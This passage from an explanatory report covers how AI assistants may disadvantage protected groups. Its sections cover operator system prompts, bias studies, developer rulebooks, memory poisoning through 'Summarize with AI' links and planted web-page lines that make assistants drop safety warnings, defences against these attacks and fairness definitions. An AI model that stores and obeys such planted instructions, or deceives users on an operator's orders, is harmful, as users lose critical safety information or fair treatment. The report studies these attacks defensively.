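The applicant might not have to mention the voucher in the chat. The assistant could get that information from its memory or from an intake form question about how the applicant planned to pay the rent. An operator could also disadvantage voucher holders without naming vouchers. If it told the model to concentrate on applicants who were likely to pass screening, the model would have to predict who those were, and its predictions would reflect its training. The landlord might not know that voucher holders were getting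 less help.

Spencer Fane warns that AI-generated answers can differ in tone, detail and clarity even when the landlord's policy is the same for everyone. A follow-up question or different phrasing may be enough to change the answer. These differences make discrimination harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Testers can still detect it, but they need more chats. Suppose the chatbot offers a viewing in 90% of chats with other applicants and 60% of chats with voucher holders (both figures are invented). A tester would need about 32 chats of each kind to detect the gap by the usual statistical standard. One chat was enough with Harbor's preprogrammed chatbot. Reading the system prompt would be even quicker, if the operator allowed it.

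### Does it matter where the operator puts the information?

An operator may also add facts about the user to a system prompt without meaning to discriminate, for example to tailor a chatbot's answers to students or nurses. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such facts have a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message, using 50 demographic groups, mostly from the GDPR's special categories.

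They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three developers. For each of 50 groups, they told the model that the user belonged to that group and asked for 200 words about every group on the list. This produced 2,500 descriptions per model for each way of telling it the user's group. A separate program scored how negative each description was.

Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the negativity of the description of group *j* when the user belongs to group *i*. The bias for group *j* is

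*B*ⱼ = maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ − minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ,

the gap between the harshest and the mildest description that any user would get. If a model's descriptions of centrists scored 0.7 for one kind of user and 0.1 for another, with all others in between, the bias would be 0.6. The researchers averaged this over the 50 groups and subtracted the average for the user's message from the average for the system prompt:

| Developer | Smaller model | Difference | Larger model | Difference |
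|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |

A positive figure means more bias with the system prompt. Five of the six models had positive figures, while GPT-4o mini showed essentially no difference. The larger model from each developer showed the bigger gap. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who often "lack the courage and conviction" to defend the nation. It described centrists in neutral terms when the same information came from the user's message.

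The researchers also tried hinting at the user's identity through tastes, habits and values. The gaps were then about half as large in the two Claude models and nearly vanished in the Gemini models, though the smaller Gemini model showed slightly more bias with the user's message.

Neumann and colleagues attribute these results to the position of the information, but their prompts also differed in wording. When the system prompt supplied the identity, it also instructed the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". When the user supplied the identity, the system prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant. A model asked to stay true to a nationalist's identity could be expected to criticize centrists more, wherever the request appears. A fairer test would put the same sentence in both places.

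Another weakness is that the measure uses only the two most extreme of 50 scores, so a single odd description can raise it. The experiment is good evidence that an operator's instructions to adapt to an identity can slant a model's answers, but weak evidence that position alone does so.

### Ranking patients and applicants

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the same models to rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as choosing who should receive an organ transplant or financial help. The user's identity had no bearing on the right order. To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which for four cases without ties is

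τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6.

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when a user's message said that the user was Black. When the system prompt said this instead, it ranked them A, C, B, D and answered in an imitation of Black American dialect. One of the six pairs of patients changed order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

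Stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given with no identity than stating it in the user's message did, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Neumann and colleagues also say the two placements moved the rankings by similar amounts overall. When the prompts only hinted at the identity, the larger models changed their rankings more if the hint was in the user's message. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title: irrelevant facts about the user can change a model's judgment whether they appear in the system prompt or the user's message.

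The people being ranked were not the users, so the experiment did not measure whether any user got worse help. The six models are also from 2024. The result is mainly a reason not to give a landlord's chatbot facts it does not need.

### What Anthropic tells Claude about operators

Developers try to limit what operators can make their models do. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says Claude should treat an operator like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer". Claude should follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. For instance, an airline might tell its chatbot not to discuss the weather so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harm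 their instructions could do.

Operators cannot override some protections for users. Claude should never facilitate clearly illegal actions against users, including "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics". It should not deceive users in ways that could cause real harm, and it should be willing to tell them what it cannot help with, even if it cannot explain why, so they can seek help elsewhere.

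If a landlord told Claude to quote Muslim applicants a higher rent, the rule against discrimination would clearly apply. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a landlord tells Claude to say that he does not take vouchers. Illinois forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income, but some other states do not. Claude may not know where the building is or what share of local voucher holders are Black, so it might reasonably give the landlord the benefit of the doubt.

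An instruction to tell voucher holders that nothing is available would be different, because Claude would have to lie to someone who needs a home. The rule against deception should prevent that even where banning vouchers is legal. The constitution therefore protects tenants better against a hidden voucher ban than against an open one like Harbor's.

It cannot protect tenants from what an operator does before the model receives any text. A landlord's software could remove flats from the list it passes to Claude whenever an intake form mentioned a voucher. Claude would then tell the tenant in good faith that nothing was available. Anthropic makes operators accept usage policies and take responsibility for how they use Claude, but a tenant could not know that the list was incomplete.

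### OpenAI's rules for developers

In the version of OpenAI's Model Spec dated 29 October 2026, nothing in a conversation can override the highest-level "root" rules, and only OpenAI can change the "system" rules below them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Operators, whom OpenAI calls developers, can change most of the other rules.

OpenAI's closest counterpart to Anthropic's ban on illegal discrimination is probably a root-level concern with breaking the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version of the spec with its predecessor and found that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on violations of applicable laws in explaining the purpose of its root rules. OpenAI's models should therefore disregard an operator's instruction to discriminate illegally, but like Claude, they would have to recognize that it was illegal.

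OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a more specific commitment among its "red lines", which Mowshowitz found unchanged. One red line rules out using OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Refusing voucher holders at a hundred properties could fit that description, but the passage is about keeping humanity in control of AI and does not define exclusion.

An earlier version also had a rule to "uphold fairness". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) listed it among OpenAI's hard constraints for its whole platform. 日本時事新聞's account of the October changes does not mention the rule, so it is unclear whether it still exists in that form.

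In the 2025 version, OpenAI also said that personalization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override any rule above the weakest level. It encouraged outside developers to follow the same principle but did not require them to, so this commitment would not cover a landlord's chatbot built on an OpenAI model.

The 2025 version also explained that developers get broad latitude because OpenAI expected those who impose overly restrictive rules on users to be "less competitive in an open market". That argument works only if users can see the restriction and the company wants to keep them as customers. A landlord that wants to avoid voucher holders doesn't mind losing them, and applicants who believe the building is full have no reason to think badly of the company.

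### Using what the model knows about a user

According to 日本時事新聞, the October 2026 version adds guidance that models should use memory and other context only where it is relevant and in proportion, and should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. A model that followed this guidance would not treat a guess that someone is poor as a fact about whether they can pay the rent.

Models should also approach questions objectively by default, unless users or developers ask for a particular perspective, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This would rule out giving nationalists a hostile description of centrists merely because they are nationalists, but it might still allow that answer in the *Position is Power* experiment, where the system prompt told the model to stay true to the user's identity.

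Another part of the guidance could make unequal treatment harder to notice. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows about a user silently or naturally where possible. Users may find such answers less awkward, but they also get fewer clues about which details shaped the answers.

### Do models follow these rules?

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

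*SpecEval* (2025) measured such gaps across 16 models from six developers. The researchers took more than 100 statements from the developers' rulebooks, generated requests to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge the answers. Compliance fell short by up to 20%. This way of judging is lenient, since a model may share the blind spots of the one it is judging.

That figure describes rules in general, so it cannot show how often a model would obey an operator that told it to discriminate. An examiner could test this directly by giving a model system prompts from three landlords: one that tells it to turn away a protected group by name, one that tells it to refuse vouchers openly, and one that tells it to say the building is full when an applicant has a voucher. The examiner would record how often the model obeys, refuses or warns the applicant. Running the test with addresses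 in Illinois and in a state without a law protecting voucher holders would show whether the model takes local law into account.

### Anti-discrimination law for operators

The law firm Spencer Fane advises landlords that they remain legally responsible for what a chatbot tells applicants, whether they built it or bought it. It expects investigators to treat the chatbot's supplier as part of the leasing office. The firm recommends contracts that let landlords audit the chatbot's answers, require prompt corrections and specify who pays for violations.

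US courts have long allowed testers to sue under the Fair Housing Act when they encounter discrimination, even if they never meant to rent. Spencer Fane points out that chatbots make testing easier, because anyone can hold many conversations remotely and keep an exact record of each.

Federal policy on disparate impact has changed since Richardson's lawsuit. In 2023, the US housing department stated that the Fair Housing Act also bars policies with an unjustified discriminatory effect, and Open Communities relied on this in announcing the case. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order did not change the Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. Tenants and charities can therefore still sue, but have less reason to expect federal help. Some of the groups that carry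 out fair-housing tests also depend on federal grants.

State law can offer a simpler route. In Illinois, a tenant can challenge a voucher ban as source-of-income discrimination without proving anything about race. The federal Act does not list source of income as a protected trait, which is why the statistics on Black voucher holders mattered so much to the federal claim.

The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, in housing and other goods and services offered to the public. If a chatbot turned away everyone on housing benefit and this put an ethnic minority at a particular disadvantage, the landlord would have to show that the rule was an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The burden of proof moves to the landlord once a tenant has established facts that suggest discrimination,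 which helps a tenant who has saved the chats but has never seen the system prompt.

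## Companies that planted instructions in assistants' memory

People with no authority over an assistant can still change how it answers, for example by planting entries in its memory, a method called memory poisoning. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying this to promote themselves.

### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, which typically put them behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI".

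Such a button is a link that opens an assistant with a message already typed. A person who clicks it expects a summary of the page, but the message also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive examples added full advertising copy. Several promoted health or financial sites, and one promoted a security vendor. Free tools generate the links, so a company needs little technical skill.

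These figures cover attempts only. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It says the effects varied by assistant and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour described in earlier reports.

Microsoft demonstrated the method with a made-up productivity website. According to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, a screenshot shows that the assistant then stored the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice.

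The companies were promoting themselves, and Microsoft describes no case in which one singled out a protected group. But the same method could plant other kinds of entries in an assistant's memory.

### Why a planted entry lasts

A malicious message normally affects only the conversation in which it appears. But once an assistant has saved it to memory, the product can add it to the model's input in any later conversation until someone removes it, even long after the user has forgotten the web page it came from.

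The assistant also has little evidence that a company wrote the entry. The link puts the company's request in the box where the user types, so the model receives it as the user's own message. The memory system then condenses the conversation into a short note about the user, which may not record where the request came from. In later conversations, the note appears alongside the user's real preferences.

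An outsider can also hide the request in a document or web page that the user asks the assistant to read. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested this on six models. For the attack to work, the assistant has to save the entry, retrieve it later and act on it:

P(entry affects an answer) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(used | retrieved).

When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the planted preferences, beliefs and personal facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. In tests where a separate program chose which memories to retrieve, the whole attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of later conversations on a related subject, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of those on unrelated subjects.

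The many other entries in a real user's memory may offer some protection against planted ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026) reports that planted entries had less effect in all five memory systems tested when the systems also held ordinary conversation histories. The planted entries still reached later tasks in four of the five systems.

### A planted preference that removes warnings

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) measured how a planted memory entry affects the quality of later answers. Five models each summarized a local news article and then wrote notes about the user. In one version, the article contained a line telling AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. The models later answered 100 everyday questions with their notes in memory. Two other models checked whether each answer left out critical information, meaning facts that could change the user's decision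 or protect them.

| Model | Saved a preference for short answers or no warnings | Answers missing critical information, ordinary article | Answers missing critical information, article with planted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 21% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 7% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 65% | 11% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 4% | 3% |

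In one question, a user with an attached garage wanted to keep a generator out of the rain. After reading the altered article, Gemini answered only "Under an eave or awning." It left out the danger of carbon monoxide, which it had put first when its memory held only facts about the user's home. In the three models that the planted line affected, at least 97% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

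The differences between models are too large to be due to chance, and the two models that resisted show that developers can prevent this. But Cahyono prompted every model to write notes after the first conversation, whereas real products save information selectively. The experiment also did not show that people would make worse decisions. When another model played the user and made a plan from each answer, harmful or uninformed plans were no more common after the planted line, probably because that model could supply many of the missing facts itself.

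### A false fact about the user

An outsider could cause discrimination by planting a false fact that places the user in a group the model serves worse. For example, a web page might lead an assistant to record that a university graduate left school at 15. This is an inference, since Microsoft found no company doing it and neither Pulipaka and colleagues nor Cahyono tested it from start to finish.

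There is good evidence that assistants can save such facts. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant 500 preferences, beliefs and facts, including 93 invented personal details such as a diabetes diagnosis or heavy credit card debt. Models saved the personal details somewhat less often than commercial messages. Across all the attacks and defences tested, GPT-5.4 saved 35% of the personal details and 43% of the commercial messages. The researchers then checked whether later conversations reflected the planted entries, but not whether the user got worse help.

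There is weaker evidence that a single false fact would make answers worse. Cahyono wrote one of four facts directly into memory: that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. The largest effect was in Gemini, where the note about English raised the share of answers missing critical information by 8 percentage points. The notes about schooling and income had no clear effect in any model. Fang and colleagues found accuracy gaps using detailed profiles rather than a single fact.

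The effect would be smaller still in an assistant that retrieves only relevant memories. If it retrieved the note about English for 5% of unrelated questions, a loss of 8 points on those questions would average 0.4 points across all unrelated questions. The results for less educated Iranian users of Claude 3 Opus suggest that a false fact combining several traits might do more harm.

To test this route, an examiner could set up accounts with identical histories and have each assistant summarize the same article. One version would plant a false identity fact and another an irrelevant fact of the same length. The examiner would later ask questions whose correct answers do not depend on the user. If *Q* is the share answered correctly and completely, the harm from the false identity is

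*D* = *Q*(irrelevant fact planted) − *Q*(identity fact planted).

The irrelevant fact controls for distraction. In a third set of accounts, the user would state the identity fact directly. Comparing these accounts with those containing the planted identity fact would show whether the source of the fact changes how the assistant treats it.

### An instruction aimed at one kind of user

An outsider could also plant an instruction to treat one kind of user differently, though this is also an inference. For example, the instruction might tell the assistant to leave out warnings whenever the user has a disability. Many people's assistants could save it, but only disabled users would get worse answers.

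An examiner could test this by giving the assistant profiles of users with and without a disability, each with and without the planted instruction. The effect on disabled users beyond any effect on everyone else is

*E* = [*Q*(disabled, without) − *Q*(disabled, with)] − [*Q*(others, without) − *Q*(others, with)],

where "with" and "without" refer to the instruction.

The outsider might not need to mention the group, and could instead put an instruction to answer without warnings on a web page that mostly disabled people read. Cahyono's results suggest that this would do far more damage in a vulnerable model than a false identity fact. *E* would be close to zero, because the memory entry harms anyone who has it. To find this kind of discrimination, an examiner would have to check which websites carry such instructions and who visits them.

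### Separating web content from the user's instructions

Microsoft says that its assistants distinguish the user's instructions from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a version of this defence that puts markers around outside text and tells the model not to form memories from it. They also tested a warning in the system prompt that they had refined by trial and error, first against the original attack and then against one adapted to the defence. The table shows the percentage of planted preferences, beliefs and personal facts that each model saved:

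| Model | No defence | Markers | Refined warning | Refined warning, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 69.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 78.8 | 0.4 | 25.2 |

Both defences worked fully for Claude and Gemini, but the markers did little to protect DeepSeek, and the adapted attack got past the warning in most tests of Kimi. Neither defence would necessarily stop the links Microsoft found, because the text in those links arrives as the user's message. The product would have to detect that a link had filled in the message box.

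Filtering suspicious text does not solve the problem either. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in outside content but none of 360 false memories written as ordinary statements, because nothing in their wording showed that they were false. A planted note about someone's schooling would probably pass for the same reason.

### Recording where each memory came from

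A product can record the source of each memory and give entries from outside sources a lower trust score. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), about 80% of attacks succeeded without such a score and none did with it, although some succeeded again when attackers forged the source. The score also penalized entries that looked like instructions, so a false claim worded as a plain fact might be more likely to succeed. *MemLineage* (2026) adds cryptographic signatures and records which earlier entries each memory came from. In one of its tests, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage.

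Karunanidhi's experiment shows that penalizing memories from outside sources can also suppress accurate ones. False memories making up 1.2% of the total cut a system's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. The default penalty for outside sources made no detectable difference. A larger penalty raised accuracy to 70% in a test where most outside content was harmless. But when the correct answers came from outside sources, accuracy fell to 4% because the system ranked the relevant memories too low to use. An assistant with such a penalty could ignore not only a false diagnosis on a website but also a real one in a hospital letter.

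An assistant can also mistake whom a memory describes, even when the source is labelled correctly. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that read each other's posts on a social network. Each attacking post quoted a conversation in which the attacker's own user stated a preference. Every post carried a label naming its author, but the three memory systems that the researchers examined in detail stored 76% to 99% of the resulting entries as preferences of the reading agent's user. The same mistake could attach a stranger's religion or disability to a user who had only asked for a summary of a forum discussion.

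### Asking before saving

Assistants could ask for permission before they save a memory, but ChatGPT usually doesn't. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that about 95% of 7,051 memory updates happened without the user requesting them, consistent with Dash and colleagues' findings. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) proposes that assistants show a short notice whenever they save something and ask for consent to save sensitive categories of information. Fence, a tool described in *What should AI forget?* (2026), lets users choose in advance which kinds of information to keep out of memory.

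A user would probably reject a false diagnosis but might approve a planted preference that sounds right. In Cahyono's experiment, the user had asked for a two-line summary, and GLM noted a preference for brevity in 45% of cases even when the article contained no planted line. Someone who had just asked for a short summary could easily accept one without realizing that it would shorten later safety advice. A rule that blocks health information would not catch such a note either.

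### Letting users review entries

Microsoft recommends that users check their saved memories, delete any they do not recognize and occasionally clear the whole memory. This can work for an obvious advertisement, but it is less useful for a planted entry that resembles a real preference, and it cannot undo advice the user has already followed. *FORGETMENOT* warns that assistants store more about users than users can see. Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically test user review, so there is little evidence of how many planted entries people would find.

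An assistant can also limit the damage from entries that nobody finds. Cahyono had models list the points a user must know, then showed them the user's preferences and had them include those points in the answer. In a test with genuine preferences for simple answers, this cut the share of answers missing critical information from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek and from 68% to 44% for Gemini. Cahyono did not test the method against the planted line.

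## Proposals to withhold identity from the assistant

If an assistant gives worse answers to people with a certain protected trait, an obvious remedy is to keep it from learning or using that trait. This approach is called attribute-blind personalization. It has four main designs: never storing the trait, storing it but passing it to the model only when relevant, warning users before they send a message that reveals it, and training the model to ignore it.

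### Never storing protected traits

The simplest design filters entries before the product saves them to memory, discarding any that match a list of protected traits. Claude's default settings follow this approach, but Dash and colleagues found with ChatGPT that a rule against storing such traits can fail in practice.

A working filter would remove explicit statements of identity, which Weeber and colleagues found had stronger effects on answers than subtler cues. But it would also remove information that people want the assistant to have. A wheelchair user would have to mention the wheelchair every time they asked about hotels, and a health assistant might lack the user's age or sex, which it needs to give correct advice.

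### Why deleting a field may not remove its effect

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called ignoring protected traits "fairness through blindness" and explained that it can fail because other details may carry the same information, which they called redundant encoding. Deleting the sex and sexual preference fields from a Facebook profile, for example, would almost certainly not hide that a man is gay. They cited a study that predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their male friends. They considered the risk very real when personalization draws on months or years of online activity, as an assistant's memory can.

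An invented example shows the effect on advice. Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men mention childcare, and an assistant suggests $5,000 less salary whenever childcare appears. The developer has deleted gender from every profile. The average loss is then

- for women, 0.8 × $5,000 = $4,000
- for men, 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000

The gap between women and men is still $3,000. A matched-pair test that changed only the user's name would miss this gap, as it would also miss the ban on housing vouchers in the leasing chatbot case.

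Dwork and colleagues proposed that someone, such as a regulator, should first decide how similar any two people are for the task at hand. If *d*(*x*, *y*) is the distance between two people and *M*(*x*) is the range of results that person *x* might get, with their probabilities, a fair system satisfies

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* measures how different the two sets of results are. Two applicants with the same job offer and qualifications would have a distance of zero, so they would have to get the same salary advice whether or not they mentioned childcare. The difficulty is agreeing on the distances.

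Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, instead asked what would have happened to the same person if their protected trait had been different. Let *A* be the trait, *X* the other known facts about the person, *U* the background factors that neither the trait nor those facts cause, and *Ŷ* the system's output. The system is counterfactually fair if

P(*Ŷ*[*A*←*a*](*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*[*A*←*a′*](*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

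for every output *y* and every other value *a′* of the trait. The arrow means "if the trait were set to this value".

The definition requires each possible output to be as likely for a person as it would have been if they had belonged to another group. Changing the person's group also changes whatever belonging to that group causes. If being a woman makes people more likely to mention childcare, a woman who got the lower salary figure might not have mentioned childcare as a man, and so might have got the higher one. The assistant therefore fails the definition even though it never learned her gender.

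Deleting a trait can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to choose them. People of one race also tend to choose red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents, so an insurer that ignores race overcharges them. Taking race into account lets the insurer separate the two reasons for owning a red car, which makes the price fair in a simple linear model.

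The salary assistant could use gender in a similar way, by adding each gender's average loss back to its members' figures. Every woman would get $4,000 more and every man $1,000 more. The average gap would disappear, but a man and a woman who sent the same message would get figures $3,000 apart. Childcare does not affect what a job is worth, so a better remedy is to stop deducting money for it.

The simplest way to achieve counterfactual fairness is to use only facts that the trait does not influence, but there may be few such facts about a person. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) notes that even study time and earlier health care can depend on protected traits. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that anyone applying the definition must first choose which alternative worlds to compare. It is hard to say what a woman's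 chat history would contain if she had been a man.

### Can a model work out the missing trait?

Models can pick up strong stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used templates to write 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of them stereotypically associated with a particular group. They then used a probe, a small program trained to read the user's group from the model's activations.

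After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. When the user asked directly about their race or other traits, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when asked for a story about the user at a festival from their culture, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop. A user who asks an assistant what it has assumed about them could therefore be falsely reassured.

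Deleting a trait can also make an assistant rely more on stereotypes. The models were generally less influenced by stereotypes when the user had stated their identity, although Llama's activations still indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the topics suggested a gender other than the stated one. A stored note that a user is a man could stop an assistant from treating him as a woman because he likes designing clothes.

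Ordinary conversations reveal much less than the earlier ones, in which every stereotyped request contained a clue. In the 2026 study of real chats by Neplenbroek and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 guessed poorly. The researchers also trained probes on two smaller models. Even with only two equally common groups to choose from, the best probes scored about 70 out of 100, compared with about 50 for random guessing.

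This supports designs that delete traits, because a model usually can't infer a deleted trait from one ordinary chat. But a proxy can affect advice even if the model never infers the trait, as childcare does in the invented example. In the 2026 study, talk of luxury travel raised Llama's salary recommendations, while talk of budgets lowered them. Users in Europe and the Americas discussed pets more often, and people who had discussed pets were more likely than others with the same symptoms to be advised to see a doctor.

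Those real proxies were much weaker than the invented one. Adding conversation topics to a statistical model of the advice reduced the influence of demographic traits by only about 15% on average. The salary gaps between groups were also smaller, at a few hundred dollars rather than $3,000. A profile built over months could contain stronger proxies, but neither study tested one.

### Passing on a trait only when it is relevant

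A product can also keep a trait in memory and decide for each question whether the model should receive it. An assistant might use a person's religion when recommending restaurants but not when suggesting a salary. One kind of filter scores how closely each memory matches the question and gives the model those that score above a threshold. Another uses a separate model to choose.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested both filters. Their 500 cases measured three kinds of failure: an irrelevant memory affects the answer, the model defers to a stored belief or trait when it should be objective, or it fails to make full use of a helpful memory. The table shows average failure rates:

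| Memories the model received | Irrelevant memory affected the answer | Model deferred to a stored belief or trait | Helpful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Only close matches to the question | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Those a separate model chose | 31% | almost unchanged | 27% |

The strict threshold stopped irrelevant memories from affecting answers but removed nearly all the benefit of memory. The separate model kept more of the benefit but gave much less protection.

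A memory that closely matches a question can also contain more than the answer needs. In an example from *HUSH-Bench* (2026), a user wanted ideas for a quiet outing alone. The memory systems retrieved useful preferences along with details of family conflict and a bereavement, and all four models tested used personal history in their suggestions. Some facts are both relevant and revealing. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of a senior job title, which signals high status but can also legitimately shape the advice.

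Some models can ignore most irrelevant memories even without a filter. Among the 18 models in *PersistBench*, irrelevant memories affected GPT-5.2's answers in 4% of cases and one Qwen3 model's in 91%. However, GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had a better balance, with irrelevant memories affecting its answers in 18% of cases and helpful ones not fully used in 2%.

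These rates are higher than users would normally see, because the researchers searched for cases that caused failures and, for the two kinds of misuse, counted a case as failed if any of three answers went wrong. An irrelevant detail in an answer also doesn't necessarily mean that the user was treated worse. The most troubling result for discrimination is that memories about education or formative experiences affected answers about health in 61% of the relevant tests. Relevance filters also did not reliably close the gaps Fang and colleagues found between advantaged and disadvantaged users.

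Instructions to the model involve a similar trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced misuse but also suppressed helpful personalization. A prompt refined automatically by trial and error achieved a better balance. It instructed the model to distinguish directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant memories, and not to treat the user's beliefs as facts.

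Privacy research has found similar problems. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites CIMemories, a test in which leading models violated privacy norms for up to 69% of the attributes tested. The paper also reports that restrictive instructions tend to cause blanket refusals. CIMemories mainly measures whether a model reveals information that is inappropriate for the task, such as medical history in a loan application, rather than whether the user gets worse advice. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that later training for helpfulness can make a model worse at judging which memories to share.

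Users could make some of these choices themselves. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one participant wanted "to use this part of the memory and not other parts". Dwork and colleagues had suggested letting people choose which attributes an online service may consider, but warned that other details could still encode the excluded ones without anyone realizing.

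### Warning users before they send a message

Attribution Shield, the tool that Dash and colleagues proposed, would act before a message reaches the assistant:

1. A small open model predicts what ChatGPT would save from the message.
2. The tool alerts the user if the prediction contains sensitive information.
3. It suggests a more general wording that serves the same purpose.

For example, it could change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The user can then ask for help without saying that they use the drug.

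The researchers built two versions, one by fine-tuning models on data from five users and the other by including ten examples in the prompt. They compared the predictions with ChatGPT's actual memories and rated 78% of the fine-tuned version's and 84% of the prompted version's as highly similar. They then tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that 94% of the fine-tuned version's suggestions and all of the prompted version's revealed less about the user than the originals did. The researchers judged that 87% and 91% of the suggestions, respectively, remained useful.

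This evidence is encouraging but limited. The graders only had to decide which of two messages revealed less, so a suggestion could pass and still reveal the trait. The researchers did not check whether ChatGPT would save fewer sensitive memories or treat users more equally after the rewording.

Rewording messages to remove personal details suits general questions better than personal ones. In one published example, a woman described her weight, symptoms and blood test result, and asked whether she might have diabetes. One suggested rewording referred only to "their personal data and symptoms". An assistant given this version would have none of the details it needed. Rewording also makes work for the user, who has to consider a warning before sending a message and trust whoever runs the tool with its contents.

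### Training the model to ignore a trait

The last design includes the trait in the model's input but trains the model to ignore it where it is irrelevant. Ordinary training can instead strengthen the trait's influence. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. One cause may be their reward model, the program that scores answers during training, which gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a White or male person.

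The researchers, most of them at Meta, developed a method that compares answers to matched prompts:

1. They collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled whether the difference should matter to the answer.
2. For pairs where it should not, the model wrote several answers to each prompt.
3. Software swapped the demographic words in one set of answers, so that both sets referred to the same kind of person.
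4. The reward model scored both sets under the same prompt, and training reduced the gap between their average scores.

If *x* and *x′* are the two prompts, *y* and *y′* the answers to them, *r* the score and τ the word swap, this method minimizes

½(E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, τ(*y′*))])² + ½(E[*r*(*x′*, *y′*)] − E[*r*(*x′*, τ(*y*))])²,

where E means the average. Scoring both sets under the same prompt cancels any general preference the reward model has for one prompt over the other. Making the better answers worse would also close the gap, so the model continues to earn rewards for quality.

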